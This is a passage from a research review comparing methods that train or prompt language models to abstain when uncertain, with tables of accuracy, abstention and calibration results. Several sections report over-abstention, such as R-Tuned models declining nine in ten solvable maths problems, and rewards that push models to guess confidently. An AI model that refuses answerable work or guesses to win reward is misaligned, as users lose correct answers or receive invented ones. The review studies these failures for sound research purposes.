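After R-Tuning, a model that had solved five problems in six declined to answer nine in ten. Most of the damage probably occurred because the model stopped writing out the steps it needs for arithmetic, rather than because it learned to say "I don't know" to anything unfamiliar. SFT on reference answers, which trains the model to give the answer directly and includes no abstentions, also lowered accuracy, to 16.3%.

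The fourth row supports this. For that version, Wei and colleagues sampled the model's own reasoning on each CRAG question and trained it on a sample that ended in the right answer. For questions that their R-Tuning baseline labels "I don't know", they used a sample that ended in "I don't know" instead. The training therefore included abstentions on the same questions as R-Tuning, yet the model still solved 79.5% of the maths problems. It declined fewer than 1% of those problems and made more errors than before, so it learned nothing useful about when to abstain on them.

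The R-Tuned model had presumably lost so much of its arithmetic ability that abstaining was often the right response. For a developer, though, this doesn't make up for the loss, because the original model could do the problems.

The three-way reward did no such damage. It removed about a fifth of the wrong answers on GSM8K and slightly increased the right ones. Its effect was much larger on factual questions, where it removed between a third and three quarters of Llama's errors. Wei and colleagues don't report GSM8K results for a model trained with the two-way reward, so the improvement there could come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the penalty for errors.

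The collapse on GSM8K doesn't directly contradict Zhang and colleagues' claim of a transferable skill, because the two teams used different training methods and metrics. Zhang and colleagues' main results are for the padding version, which withholds no answers, and their metric, average precision, doesn't account for abstention. Wei and colleagues' baseline corresponds to the replacement version, and they counted each abstention as a missed chance to answer correctly.

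The studies also differ in how far the test questions are from the training data. Zhang and colleagues moved from one kind of short factual question to another, or between school subjects in the same multiple-choice format. None of these tests depended on the model writing out long calculations, so they could not have revealed that it had stopped doing so. Their results support a modest ability to rank answers on similar questions, but they don't show that a model trained to replace answers with abstentions will abstain sensibly on a new task. In An and Xu's experiments, R-Tuning did well only on its training dataset, which also suggests that the gains may not transfer.

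### Stated confidence on unfamiliar tasks

On unfamiliar questions, a model trained to state its confidence can remain good at ranking its answers while the numbers it states become badly wrong. Damani and colleagues tested their RLCR models on tasks outside their training data. The model trained on HotpotQA answered questions from six other datasets, covering trivia, common sense, graduate-level science and mathematics. The model trained on mathematics answered questions from five, including HotpotQA. The figures below are averages over the unfamiliar datasets, except for the ECE on familiar ones. The table shows the better calibrated of the two separate classifiers that Damani and colleagues trained.

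| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar | ECE, familiar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on HotpotQA** | | | | |
| None, stated | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only, stated | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness-only, separate classifier | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| **Trained on mathematics** | | | | |
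| None, stated | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Correctness-only, stated | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Correctness-only, separate classifier | 52.5% | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| RLCR, stated | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| RLCR after supervised warm-up, stated | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

RLCR reduced the base model's calibration error on unfamiliar datasets from 0.40 to 0.21, while correctness-only training raised it to 0.46. But 0.21 is seven times the error on HotpotQA. If the 0.21 error came entirely from overconfidence, answers given with 80% confidence would be right about 59% of the time.

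A consistency check suggests that overconfidence is a large part of the problem. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's average confidence in each distinct answer. If only one answer can be right, the sum should not exceed 1. The sums clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar datasets, where the model gave substantial confidence to contradictory answers. The excess was smaller than after correctness-only training.

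Its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones transferred much better. AUROC was 0.69 on HotpotQA and averaged 0.68 elsewhere, whereas the separate classifier's fell from 0.66 to 0.58. This is encouraging because developers can correct general overconfidence with temperature scaling if they have some graded answers from the new area.

Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR might transfer better than a classifier: the model writes an analysis of its uncertainty, its confidence has to keep adapting as its answers improve during training, and a single network produces both the answers and the confidence estimates. Their ablation tests only the first reason. When they told the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA to skip the analysis, its error on unfamiliar datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26, still far below the 0.46 after correctness-only training. Prompting the correctness-only model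 to write the same kind of analysis lowered its error only to 0.39, so most of the benefit came from the reward.

Training on mathematics transferred less well. RLCR was only slightly better than the separate classifier on calibration and ranking, and its accuracy was 1.6 points lower.

The supervised warm-up produced the best calibration on unfamiliar tasks but lowered accuracy on them. Before reinforcement learning, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500 maths examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Accuracy on mathematics hardly changed, at 72.2% with the warm-up and 72.7% without it. On the five unfamiliar datasets, accuracy was 43.8% with the warm-up and 50.9% without it. The lower figure was also 4 points below the base model. Damani and colleagues suspect catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites older abilities.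 A developer who tested only on mathematics would have chosen the version with the warm-up without noticing the lower accuracy on other tasks.

Zhang and colleagues found that calibration worsened less with the version of R-Tuning that labels questions by how much the model's sampled answers vary. For LLaMA-13B, ECE rose from 0.06 on familiar kinds of ParaRel fact to 0.12 on unfamiliar ones. On MMLU, it fell from 0.12 on familiar subjects to 0.08 on new ones, so calibration doesn't always get worse on unfamiliar questions.

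### Other reasons to abstain

The training methods discussed so far mostly teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact, and the model might handle questions with no determinable answer differently.

Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning on three sets of questions unlike the training data. FalseQA has questions that contradict common sense, such as why mice can catch cats. NEC asks about invented things, such as the lifespan of an animal that doesn't exist. SelfAware includes questions with no agreed answer. The padding version declined between 87% and 99% of them, depending on the model and test, and the replacement version declined at least 97%. Models fine-tuned in the ordinary way declined at most 35%.

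These rates are less impressive than they look, because all the questions were unanswerable and a model that always abstained would have scored 100%. The replacement models already declined 52% to 98% of unfamiliar MMLU questions, all of which have answers. To show that a model recognises a false premise, a test must also include similar questions with true premises.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. One of their examples asks for x² + y without defining y. They first used supervised fine-tuning on about 4,600 examples from 12 datasets in AbstentionBench, a collection of questions with various reasons to abstain. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone, about 30% of which lacked necessary information.

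The reward differs from TruthRL's in a way that affects what the model can learn. Leaving aside a point for the correct format, an answerable problem earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". An unanswerable problem earns 0.3 for "I don't know", another 0.7 if a checking model accepts the explanation, and 0 for anything else. Suppose the model thinks a problem is unanswerable with probability u and could solve it with probability p if it were answerable. Then, if its explanation would be accepted, abstaining has the higher expected reward when

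u − (1 − u) > (1 − u) × p

So even a model that can't solve the problem (p = 0) should guess unless the probability that the problem is unanswerable (u) exceeds 50%. If its explanation would be rejected, u has to exceed 77%. The reward trains a model to detect defective questions but discourages it from saying that it can't solve a sound one.

The table shows results before and after training. Abstain-Test draws on the same sources as the training data, while the other tests were new. The middle three tests make up Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice benchmark from which Liang and colleagues removed the "I don't know" option.

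| Test | Right, answerable | Abstained, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test | 48.8% → 57.2% | 18.8% → 20.4% | 9.4% → 68.1% |
| South Indian classical music | 20.1% → 20.4% | 35.4% → 38.9% | 39.7% → 45.5% |
| MMLU | 56.7% → 57.7% | 4.6% → 2.6% | 15.0% → 14.6% |
| PopQA (facts about well-known and obscure subjects) | 77.6% → 77.4% | 8.6% → 12.0% | 35.8% → 60.6% |
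| SelfAware | not tested | not tested | 82.3% → 91.4% |

The improvement on Abstain-Test is large and selective. On new datasets, the improvement is clear only for PopQA, where abstention rose by 25 points on unanswerable questions and 3 on answerable ones. On the music questions, abstention rose by similar amounts on both kinds, and on MMLU, abstention didn't improve. Liang and colleagues used only the unanswerable questions from SelfAware, so the gain there has the same weakness as Zhang and colleagues' results.

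Learning to spot defective questions seems to help a model only slightly in recognising its own ignorance. If every response was an answer or an abstention, wrong answers to answerable music questions fell from 44.5% to 40.7%. On PopQA they fell from 13.8% to 10.6%, and on MMLU they rose by one percentage point. This is unsurprising given how the reward treats abstention on answerable problems.

Training on one kind of defective question seems to help with others. In one experiment, Liang and colleagues skipped the SFT stage and so trained the model only on mathematics problems with missing information. Its abstention rate on the unanswerable questions in Abstain-Test rose from 9.4% to 65.1%, while abstention on answerable ones fell from 18.8% to 12.5%. Abstain-Test covers eight areas, including medicine, ethics and fact-checking, but it also includes mathematics of the same kind as the training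 problems. Part of the gain therefore isn't transfer, and the overall figures don't show how large that part is.

Without SFT, the model gave a correct explanation for only 8.5% of unanswerable questions, compared with 55.1% after both SFT and reinforcement learning. This was probably partly because the checking model used in training rejected many good explanations. In a sample of maths explanations, it rejected 94 of the 153 that a stronger model accepted. A model that hadn't been through SFT would rarely earn the extra 0.7 reward, so reinforcement learning had few good explanations to build on.

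Liang and colleagues raised the untrained model's abstention on unanswerable questions to 59.2% by putting five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable. Prompting therefore produced much of the behaviour without training, though the prompted model also declined 23.2% of answerable questions. When they trained the model without unanswerable questions, it answered 67.5% of answerable questions correctly, 10 points more than Abstain-R1, but abstained on only 4.4% of unanswerable ones.

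Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, started from a different observation. Reasoning models often noticed early that information was missing, within about the first quarter of their reasoning, and then kept going. People in a comparison experiment took about as long over unanswerable questions as over answerable ones. The researchers therefore designed a reward that penalises reasoning after that point:

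reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

where n is the number of sentences in the reasoning and k is the position of the first one that mentions missing information. "Correct" is 1 for a right answer to an answerable question or an abstention on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. A correct abstention that notices the gap in sentence 5 and stops there earns 1. If the reasoning continues to sentence 20, it earns 0.625.

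The new reward was used to train three reasoning models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. On average, abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 15 to 18 percentage points (the abstract and the main text give different figures), while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. Reasoning on unanswerable questions shrank from 1,261 tokens to 591. A reward for correctness alone also increased abstention and lowered accuracy by only 2 points, but it left the reasoning at 1,170 tokens. Shorter reasoning is therefore the clearest benefit of the new reward. A plain penalty on length shortened the reasoning even more but lowered accuracy by 9 points.

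This is weaker evidence of transfer than the variety of questions suggests. The test covered false premises, outdated information, subjective questions and missing details, but the training and test questions were separate samples from the same two benchmarks. Training and the main tests also used the same prompt, which warned the models that information might be missing, and ordinary users rarely give such a warning. Tsvilodub and colleagues did try another prompt, but it too gave the models a hint, telling them to ask for clarification when a question was unclear. It also called the task very important and asked for detailed reasoning. The trained 4-billion-parameter models responded with longer reasoning, so they had not simply learned to be brief.

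Neither study establishes whether the gains hold in other languages or longer conversations. Liang and colleagues tested mainly English question answering, and Tsvilodub and colleagues used only English. Both used separate questions, so a model that abstains correctly on these tests might still answer when a user repeats the question and insists.

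## Does later training undo the gains?

Developers often train a model further after it has learned to abstain, for example on a company's own records or on mathematics problems. This can remove much of the abstention, even if the new training is unrelated to it. The experiments on this mostly start from ordinary instruction-tuned models, which already admit ignorance to some extent, rather than from models trained with R-Tuning or TruthRL. They show how easily further training weakens abstention in general, but don't measure how long the gains from those methods last.

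### Learning new facts

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on facts that neither model could have known. Two of the training sets, PISTOL and TOFU, contain invented facts, and the third covers news from the first half of 2025. The researchers then asked each model a separate set of unanswerable questions, and people judged whether the replies properly acknowledged that the model didn't know.

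Ordinary full fine-tuning taught both models the new facts perfectly, but afterward neither acknowledged ignorance on any test question. Before training, when asked whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025 (Pope Francis's), Llama answered that it had no information. After training on the unrelated PISTOL data, it answered that a 14-year-old boy had died. This fits Kang and colleagues' account of why models invent answers, because every training example pairs an unfamiliar question with a specific, confident answer.

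The remedy, SEAT, changes the training in two ways.

1. It freezes a random 80% of the model's parameters and updates only the rest, which limits how far the model can drift overall.
2. It copies each training example, replaces the subject's name with an invented one, and penalises the model for responding to the copy differently from the original model.

The quantity that training minimises is

loss on the new facts + γ × KL(original model ‖ trained model)

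where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' predictions on the altered copies are, and γ sets the weight of the penalty. If the model learns where one author was born, the penalty discourages it from inventing a birthplace for an author it has never heard of. SEAT needs no "I don't know" examples, but it can only preserve caution that the original model already had.

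The table shows how often the models acknowledged ignorance on the unanswerable questions. Experience replay mixes other data into the training.

| Training | Llama3-8B: PISTOL / TOFU / news | Qwen2.5-7B: PISTOL / TOFU / news |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
| R-Tuning | 0.5 / 2.1 / 0% | 5.2 / 18.9 / 6.8% |
| Experience replay | 80.6 / 48.7 / 65.4% | 63.9 / 73.3 / 78.0% |
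| SEAT | 95.4 / 97.7 / 97.7% | 100 / 99.4 / 100% |

For Llama trained on PISTOL, the penalty and freezing together preserved abstention on 95.4% of the questions, compared with 63.0% for the penalty alone and 80.6% for freezing alone. The models still recalled 99.1% of the facts in a test of ordinary knowledge, so they were not simply abstaining from everything. The 80% setting worked best on the same unanswerable questions used for the headline results, so those results may be slightly optimistic.

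### Training for reasoning

*AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It covers six reasons to abstain:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question has a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the context lacks a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight when the owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram
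- the user's intention is unclear

The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Pointing out a false premise or giving a suitable caveat also counts. Another language model judges the responses, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a test sample.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models from which their developers had started.

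| Models | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct → DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct → s1.1 32B | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |

Abstention fell by 24 percentage points on average, while accuracy rose by 4. Abstention also fell on mathematics and science questions, the subjects reasoning training targets. Letting s1.1 reason longer raised its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

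Part of the drop may come from the test. The researchers cut off the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and inserted the words "Final Answer", which encourages a definite answer. The instruction-tuned models did not get this prompt. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the drop may be smaller or larger in current models.

These two comparisons do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because both reasoning models learned through SFT on reasoning written by other models. Tülu 3 provides a better test because it is an open series of models with a published version after each training stage.

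| Stage | 8B: accuracy / abstention | 70B: accuracy / abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 42% / 44% | 50% / 49% |
| After SFT | 65% / 43% | 70% / 57% |
| After preference training | 74% / 53% | 79% / 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 75% / 51% | 79% / 66% |

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement stage degrades abstention, but average abstention scores fell by only one or two points. Preference training raised both accuracy and abstention, so a model can become more accurate without becoming less cautious.

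Tülu also comes closest to showing whether abstention taught by example survives later training. Its training data include part of CoCoNot, a dataset about when a model should decline, and most of the resulting abstention remained after reinforcement learning. However, CoCoNot is also one of AbstentionBench's sources, so the Tülu models had been trained on questions similar to some of those in the test. On questions with missing context, abstention dropped sharply during SFT, possibly because the training data had few such examples.

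### Mixing in unanswerable problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found a larger loss when they trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0, which creates the incentive to guess described earlier. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, fell from 30% to 8%. Abstention fell in the other models too, but their rates were already low before training, between 0 and about 20% when averaged over three sets of unanswerable questions.

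Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions, for example by deleting a necessary condition or making it vague. On these problems, a model earned the point only by answering "I don't know." The table compares the models trained with and without the unanswerable problems. SUM is the researchers' own set of unanswerable problems, and the accuracy column averages five mathematics tests with equal weight.

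| Model | UMWP: abstained | SelfAware: abstained | SUM: abstained | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 49.4% → 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 33.8% → 31.8% |

In three of the four models, the mixture raised abstention far above its original level. Average accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points. The largest drop on any one test was 10 points, on AMC 23, which has only 40 problems.

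The reward helps explain why the share of unanswerable problems matters. With u as the probability that a problem is unanswerable and p as the model's chance of solving it otherwise, as for Abstain-R1, abstaining has the higher expected reward when

u > (1 − u) × p

A model that can't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones has to rely on their shares in the mix. If 10% of the problems are unanswerable, it should abstain when its chance of solving an answerable one is below one in nine. If 50% are unanswerable, it should abstain unless that chance is 100%.

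When half the training problems were unanswerable, average accuracy fell from about 36% to 25% for Llama and from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B, but hardly changed for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Making only 1% of the problems unanswerable had almost no effect on abstention. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't abstain reliably until the share reached 30%, so no single share suits every model.

The tests do not show whether accuracy on factual questions fell, because all five accuracy tests were in mathematics and the SelfAware questions were again all unanswerable. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 99% abstention rate on SelfAware may therefore partly reflect a reluctance to answer any factual question.

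### Changes in confidence

Later training also changes how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same pool of mathematics problems. One learned from a larger model's correct solutions through SFT, and another learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness. The third used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the larger model's token probabilities on them.

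Li and colleagues measured confidence from token probabilities instead of asking the model to state it:

confidence at one token = −(1/k) × sum of log p over the k most likely tokens

This is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the logarithms for the others are then strongly negative.

The researchers checked whether the model's confidence just before it began reasoning predicted whether it would solve a problem. They also sampled many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, first among all the solutions and then among only the most confident 10%. The figures are averages over four tests.

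| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the reinforcement-trained model tended to be more confident about the problems it would fail. After it finished its solutions, though, it was the only trained model for which selecting solutions by confidence helped. During reasoning, the SFT model gave the most useful confidence signal. When the researchers stopped low-confidence solutions early, using only 30% of the tokens, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 18.8% to 26.9%.

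The score before reasoning is a limited measure because it depends only on how predictable the first token of the solution is. Three of the four tests are also very small. Although Li and colleagues describe their results as calibration, AUROC and selection by confidence test only how well confidence ranks answers by correctness. The results are therefore compatible with Damani and colleagues' finding that correctness-only training made stated confidence less accurate on unfamiliar datasets.

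Further training can also repair calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), SFT restored well-calibrated confidence in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy mainly by raising accuracy. SFT on GSM8K's original answers lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while SFT on the model's own answers raised it to 94.6%.

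The amount of SFT matters too. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that the ranking of answers by confidence can worsen by up to 0.29 from one pass over the training data to the next, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer who checks confidence scores only once may therefore release a later version whose scores are much less useful.

### Is the ability lost, or only its expression?

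A model may answer an unanswerable question because it failed to detect the problem, or it may have detected the problem and answered anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the reasoning of reasoning models often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. Counting those doubts as abstentions also produced more false alarms, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages self-questioning.

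In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models on SUM problems. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. R1-Distill-Llama-8B did so for 17% of the unanswerable problems and invented an answer for 28%. Its most common failure, on the other 55%, was to keep reasoning until it ran out of tokens.

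The researchers interrupted the reasoning at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of cases where a model had failed to finish, it correctly abstained at one of these points. The models could often also explain what was wrong, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had told them in the prompt that the question was unanswerable.

Liu and colleagues also trained linear probes on the models' hidden activations to distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems. The probes' accuracy increased as the models reasoned and exceeded 80% by the end for most models. The researchers then used the probes to improve abstention without changing the models' parameters. When a probe indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, a program inserted a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to stop if it was. The program also let the model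 finish early.

| Model | Abstained, unanswerable | Right, answerable |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

Abstention rose a lot with little loss of accuracy, so these models must have retained much of the ability to detect defective problems. The probes might partly have learned to recognise o3-mini's editing style, but the method also raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's abstention from 31% to 55% on UMWP, a dataset from another source. The comparison covers only finished reasoning models, so it can't rule out that the ability was stronger before their reasoning training. Shi and colleagues' results also suggest that the ability survives, because their two instruction-tuned models often learned to abstain within the first 50 training steps.

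Fine-tuning on new facts may do deeper damage. Shen and colleagues plotted the hidden states of Llama3-8B-Instruct for questions about well-known facts and questions about invented ones. The two groups were clearly separate before training but overlapped after ordinary fine-tuning on PISTOL. The overlap doesn't prove that the model had lost the distinction, because a probe can find differences that don't show up in a plot of a few dimensions. But telling these questions apart is also harder than the task Liu and colleagues studied. A model can work through a mathematics problem and discover that a condition is missing, whereas a question about an unknown person may look exactly like one about a person the model knows.

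## Does fine-tuning beat prompting or a separate answer checker?

A developer who wants fewer wrong answers can avoid retraining the model by telling it in the prompt that it may abstain, or by using a separate checker to score each finished answer and withhold the doubtful ones. Fine-tuning should be credited only with gains beyond what these cheaper methods achieve. Few experiments so far have included a strong checker, but Damani and colleagues' separate classifier performed nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA.

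### What a prompt can do

A small change to the prompt can make a model abstain often. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* tested three commercial models on true/false logic questions that all had a definite answer. Adding "Unknown" as a third option led the models to choose it for 34.5% of the questions and lowered their average accuracy from 79.3% to 59.5%. Adding an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" instead had nearly the same effect. Adding "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions changed little.

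The researchers argue that the models are imitating the surface pattern of abstention, because when they removed the option to abstain, the models got about 66% of the abstained questions right. But random guessing would get 50%, so 66% is what a model would score if it knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest. The published rates also imply that the option to abstain cut wrong answers from about 21% to 6% of all questions, with 1.3 right answers lost for each wrong one removed. Withholding answers at random would have lost almost four, so the extra abstentions were far from arbitrary, even though they removed more right answers than wrong ones.

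Prompts are much worse at controlling how cautious a model is. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from three training stages of four model families. The prompt told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below a threshold, which is a version of OpenAI's rule. A second version added a line telling the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The table shows average abstention rates on 500 factual questions.

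| Prompt | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rule and "I abstain" line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line made the models abstain far more often, but changing the threshold had almost no effect. With the rule alone, the models abstained slightly less when the threshold was stricter, and at the 75% threshold all 12 scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. One model was inconsistent on 40% of the questions, answering at a strict threshold but abstaining at a looser one.

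Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. The results may not apply to the strongest models. Four frontier models in OpenAI's own case study abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% they all still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

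### Prompting and training on chosen topics

*Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning as ways to make models refuse questions about a chosen harmless topic, such as rivers. This tests whether a model detects a topic, not whether it detects its own uncertainty.

They also tried activation steering, which changes the model's hidden states while it runs. If a question resembles the forbidden topic, a program adds a vector that pushes the model towards refusing. A good method would refuse questions about the topic and its subtopics (e.g. the Nile) but answer those about related topics (e.g. oceans). The table shows results averaged across the four open models.

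| Method | Refused, chosen topic | Refused, subtopics | Answered, related topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 78% | 54% | 79% |
| Instruction with six examples | 92% | 72% | 67% |
| Activation steering | 87% | 61% | 86% |
| SFT | 87% | 79% | 69% |
| SFT and preference training | 63% | 46% | 85% |

SFT carried over best to subtopics, but it made the models refuse almost a third of questions about related topics. It needed 1,920 training examples per topic, compared with six for the better prompt. With that prompt, GPT-4o refused 99.7% of questions about the chosen topic and 80% of those about subtopics, but answered 95% of those about related topics. So a developer with access to a stronger model may not need fine-tuning for this task.

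### A checker compared with reinforcement learning

Terven and colleagues used Qwen3-14B to compare the two main approaches to abstention on factual questions. One trains the answering model to abstain. The other leaves that model unchanged and trains a checker to decide which answers the user sees.

Their cheapest checker is a calibrated filter. The original model reads a question with its own proposed answer and judges whether the answer is true or false. If z is the difference between its raw scores for the words "True" and "False", the estimated chance that the answer is right is

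p = 1 / (1 + e^−(αz + β))

The researchers fitted α and β on 500 graded TriviaQA answers. The user sees the answer only if p exceeds the requested threshold.

The learned checker uses the same formula, but its z comes from a fine-tuned copy of the model. Terven and colleagues trained this copy on 8,000 graded answers, four for each of 2,000 questions, to predict which were right. Because the checker is itself fine-tuned, the experiment is about which part of the system to fine-tune.

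For the other route, they trained four versions of the answering model with reinforcement learning, at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%. The first version compared responses in groups of four and saw each question at only one threshold. The second used groups of eight, and the third also saw each question at all three thresholds. The fourth was like the third, except that its reward always used the penalty for 75%, regardless of the threshold in the prompt.

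The main tests used thresholds of 65% and 85%, which the reinforcement learning did not include. The table averages results over both thresholds and, for trained systems, over three training runs. At threshold t, a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t, and abstaining scores 0.

| Method | TriviaQA: coverage / selective risk / score | NQ-Open: coverage / selective risk / score |
|---|---|---|
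| Threshold in the prompt, no training | 79.4% / 42.9% / −0.141 | 57.1% / 74.1% / −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning, groups of four | 27.5% / 28.7% / −0.009 | 12.8% / 55.6% / −0.038 |
| Groups of eight | 31.0% / 25.7% / −0.001 | 12.5% / 54.1% / −0.036 |
| Groups of eight, all thresholds | 27.6% / 22.1% / +0.009 | 10.0% / 48.5% / −0.023 |
| Same, fixed penalty | 46.3% / 31.0% / −0.027 | 23.4% / 58.5% / −0.077 |
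| Filter without calibration | 71.0% / 35.7% / −0.075 | 50.7% / 70.4% / −0.229 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% / 23.0% / +0.024 | 10.7% / 63.6% / −0.031 |
| Learned checker | 30.9% / 14.5% / +0.042 | 9.5% / 43.0% / −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, every training method did far better than the prompt alone, but so did the calibrated filter, which required fitting only two numbers. The best reinforcement-learning version had about the same selective risk as the filter and somewhat higher coverage.

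The learned checker was better than the filter on both measures. Its score was 0.018 higher, with a 99% interval of 0.010 to 0.026, and it was ahead in all three runs. The extra graded answers don't explain this by themselves, because a control filter that used all 8,000 of them did no better than the original. The checker ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78.

The rise in average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% comes almost entirely from the stricter 85% threshold, where the filter showed only two of 2,000 answers and the checker showed 20.9%. The 65% threshold gives a cleaner comparison because coverage was about 40% for both. At that threshold, the checker reduced selective risk from 23.0% to 16.2%.

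The reinforcement-learning comparisons were inconclusive. Larger groups, training at several thresholds and a penalty that matched the prompt each raised the average TriviaQA score, but the 99% interval for each effect included zero. The matching penalty had the largest average effect (0.036), but it lowered the score in one of the three runs. One possible reason is that the threshold cancels out of the update when every sampled response is an answer, as explained earlier.

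The methods used different amounts of training data and time, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning is worse in general. Each reinforcement-learning run used 504 questions, half the number first planned, while the checker learned from 2,000. But a reinforcement-learning run took about two hours, while a checker run took less than 40 minutes, not counting the time to prepare the checker's training answers. In an earlier experiment with a different training recipe, penalising wrong answers raised Qwen3-14B's TriviaQA score by 0.167 compared with a correctness-only reward, but the model was still not clearly better than a calibrated filter.

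### A new dataset and a strict grader

On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, every method scored worse than abstaining on every question would have. The checker and filter had been calibrated only on TriviaQA. At the 65% threshold, an answer is worth showing if its chance of being wrong is below 35%, but 45.7% of the checker's shown answers were wrong. At the 85% threshold, the limit is 15%, but 33.8% were wrong.

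The checker still ranked NQ-Open answers better than the filter did (AUROC 0.79 versus 0.65), but its probabilities were too high for the new questions. Damani and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested RLCR on unfamiliar datasets.

The failure may be smaller than reported, because the grader used exact matching, which can reject valid answers. Terven and colleagues audited 150 responses by having ChatGPT suggest a label for each and one person review it. Of the 62 that exact matching had marked wrong, the reviewer judged 40 correct and three unclear. The researchers chose the sample to cover different kinds of response, so these figures are not an estimate of the overall grading error.

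Correcting the audited answers hardly changed the checker's lead over the filter on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, the corrections raised the checker's score from −0.012 to −0.004, with a 95% interval of −0.015 to 0.006, so the checker might be slightly better or worse than always abstaining. Most answers remain unaudited. Exact matching also supplied the training signal for both routes, so the models learned to treat some valid answers as errors. The effect of such errors can be large, as Wei and colleagues found when a rule-based grader led their model to abstain on almost everything.

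### Better answers or better abstentions?

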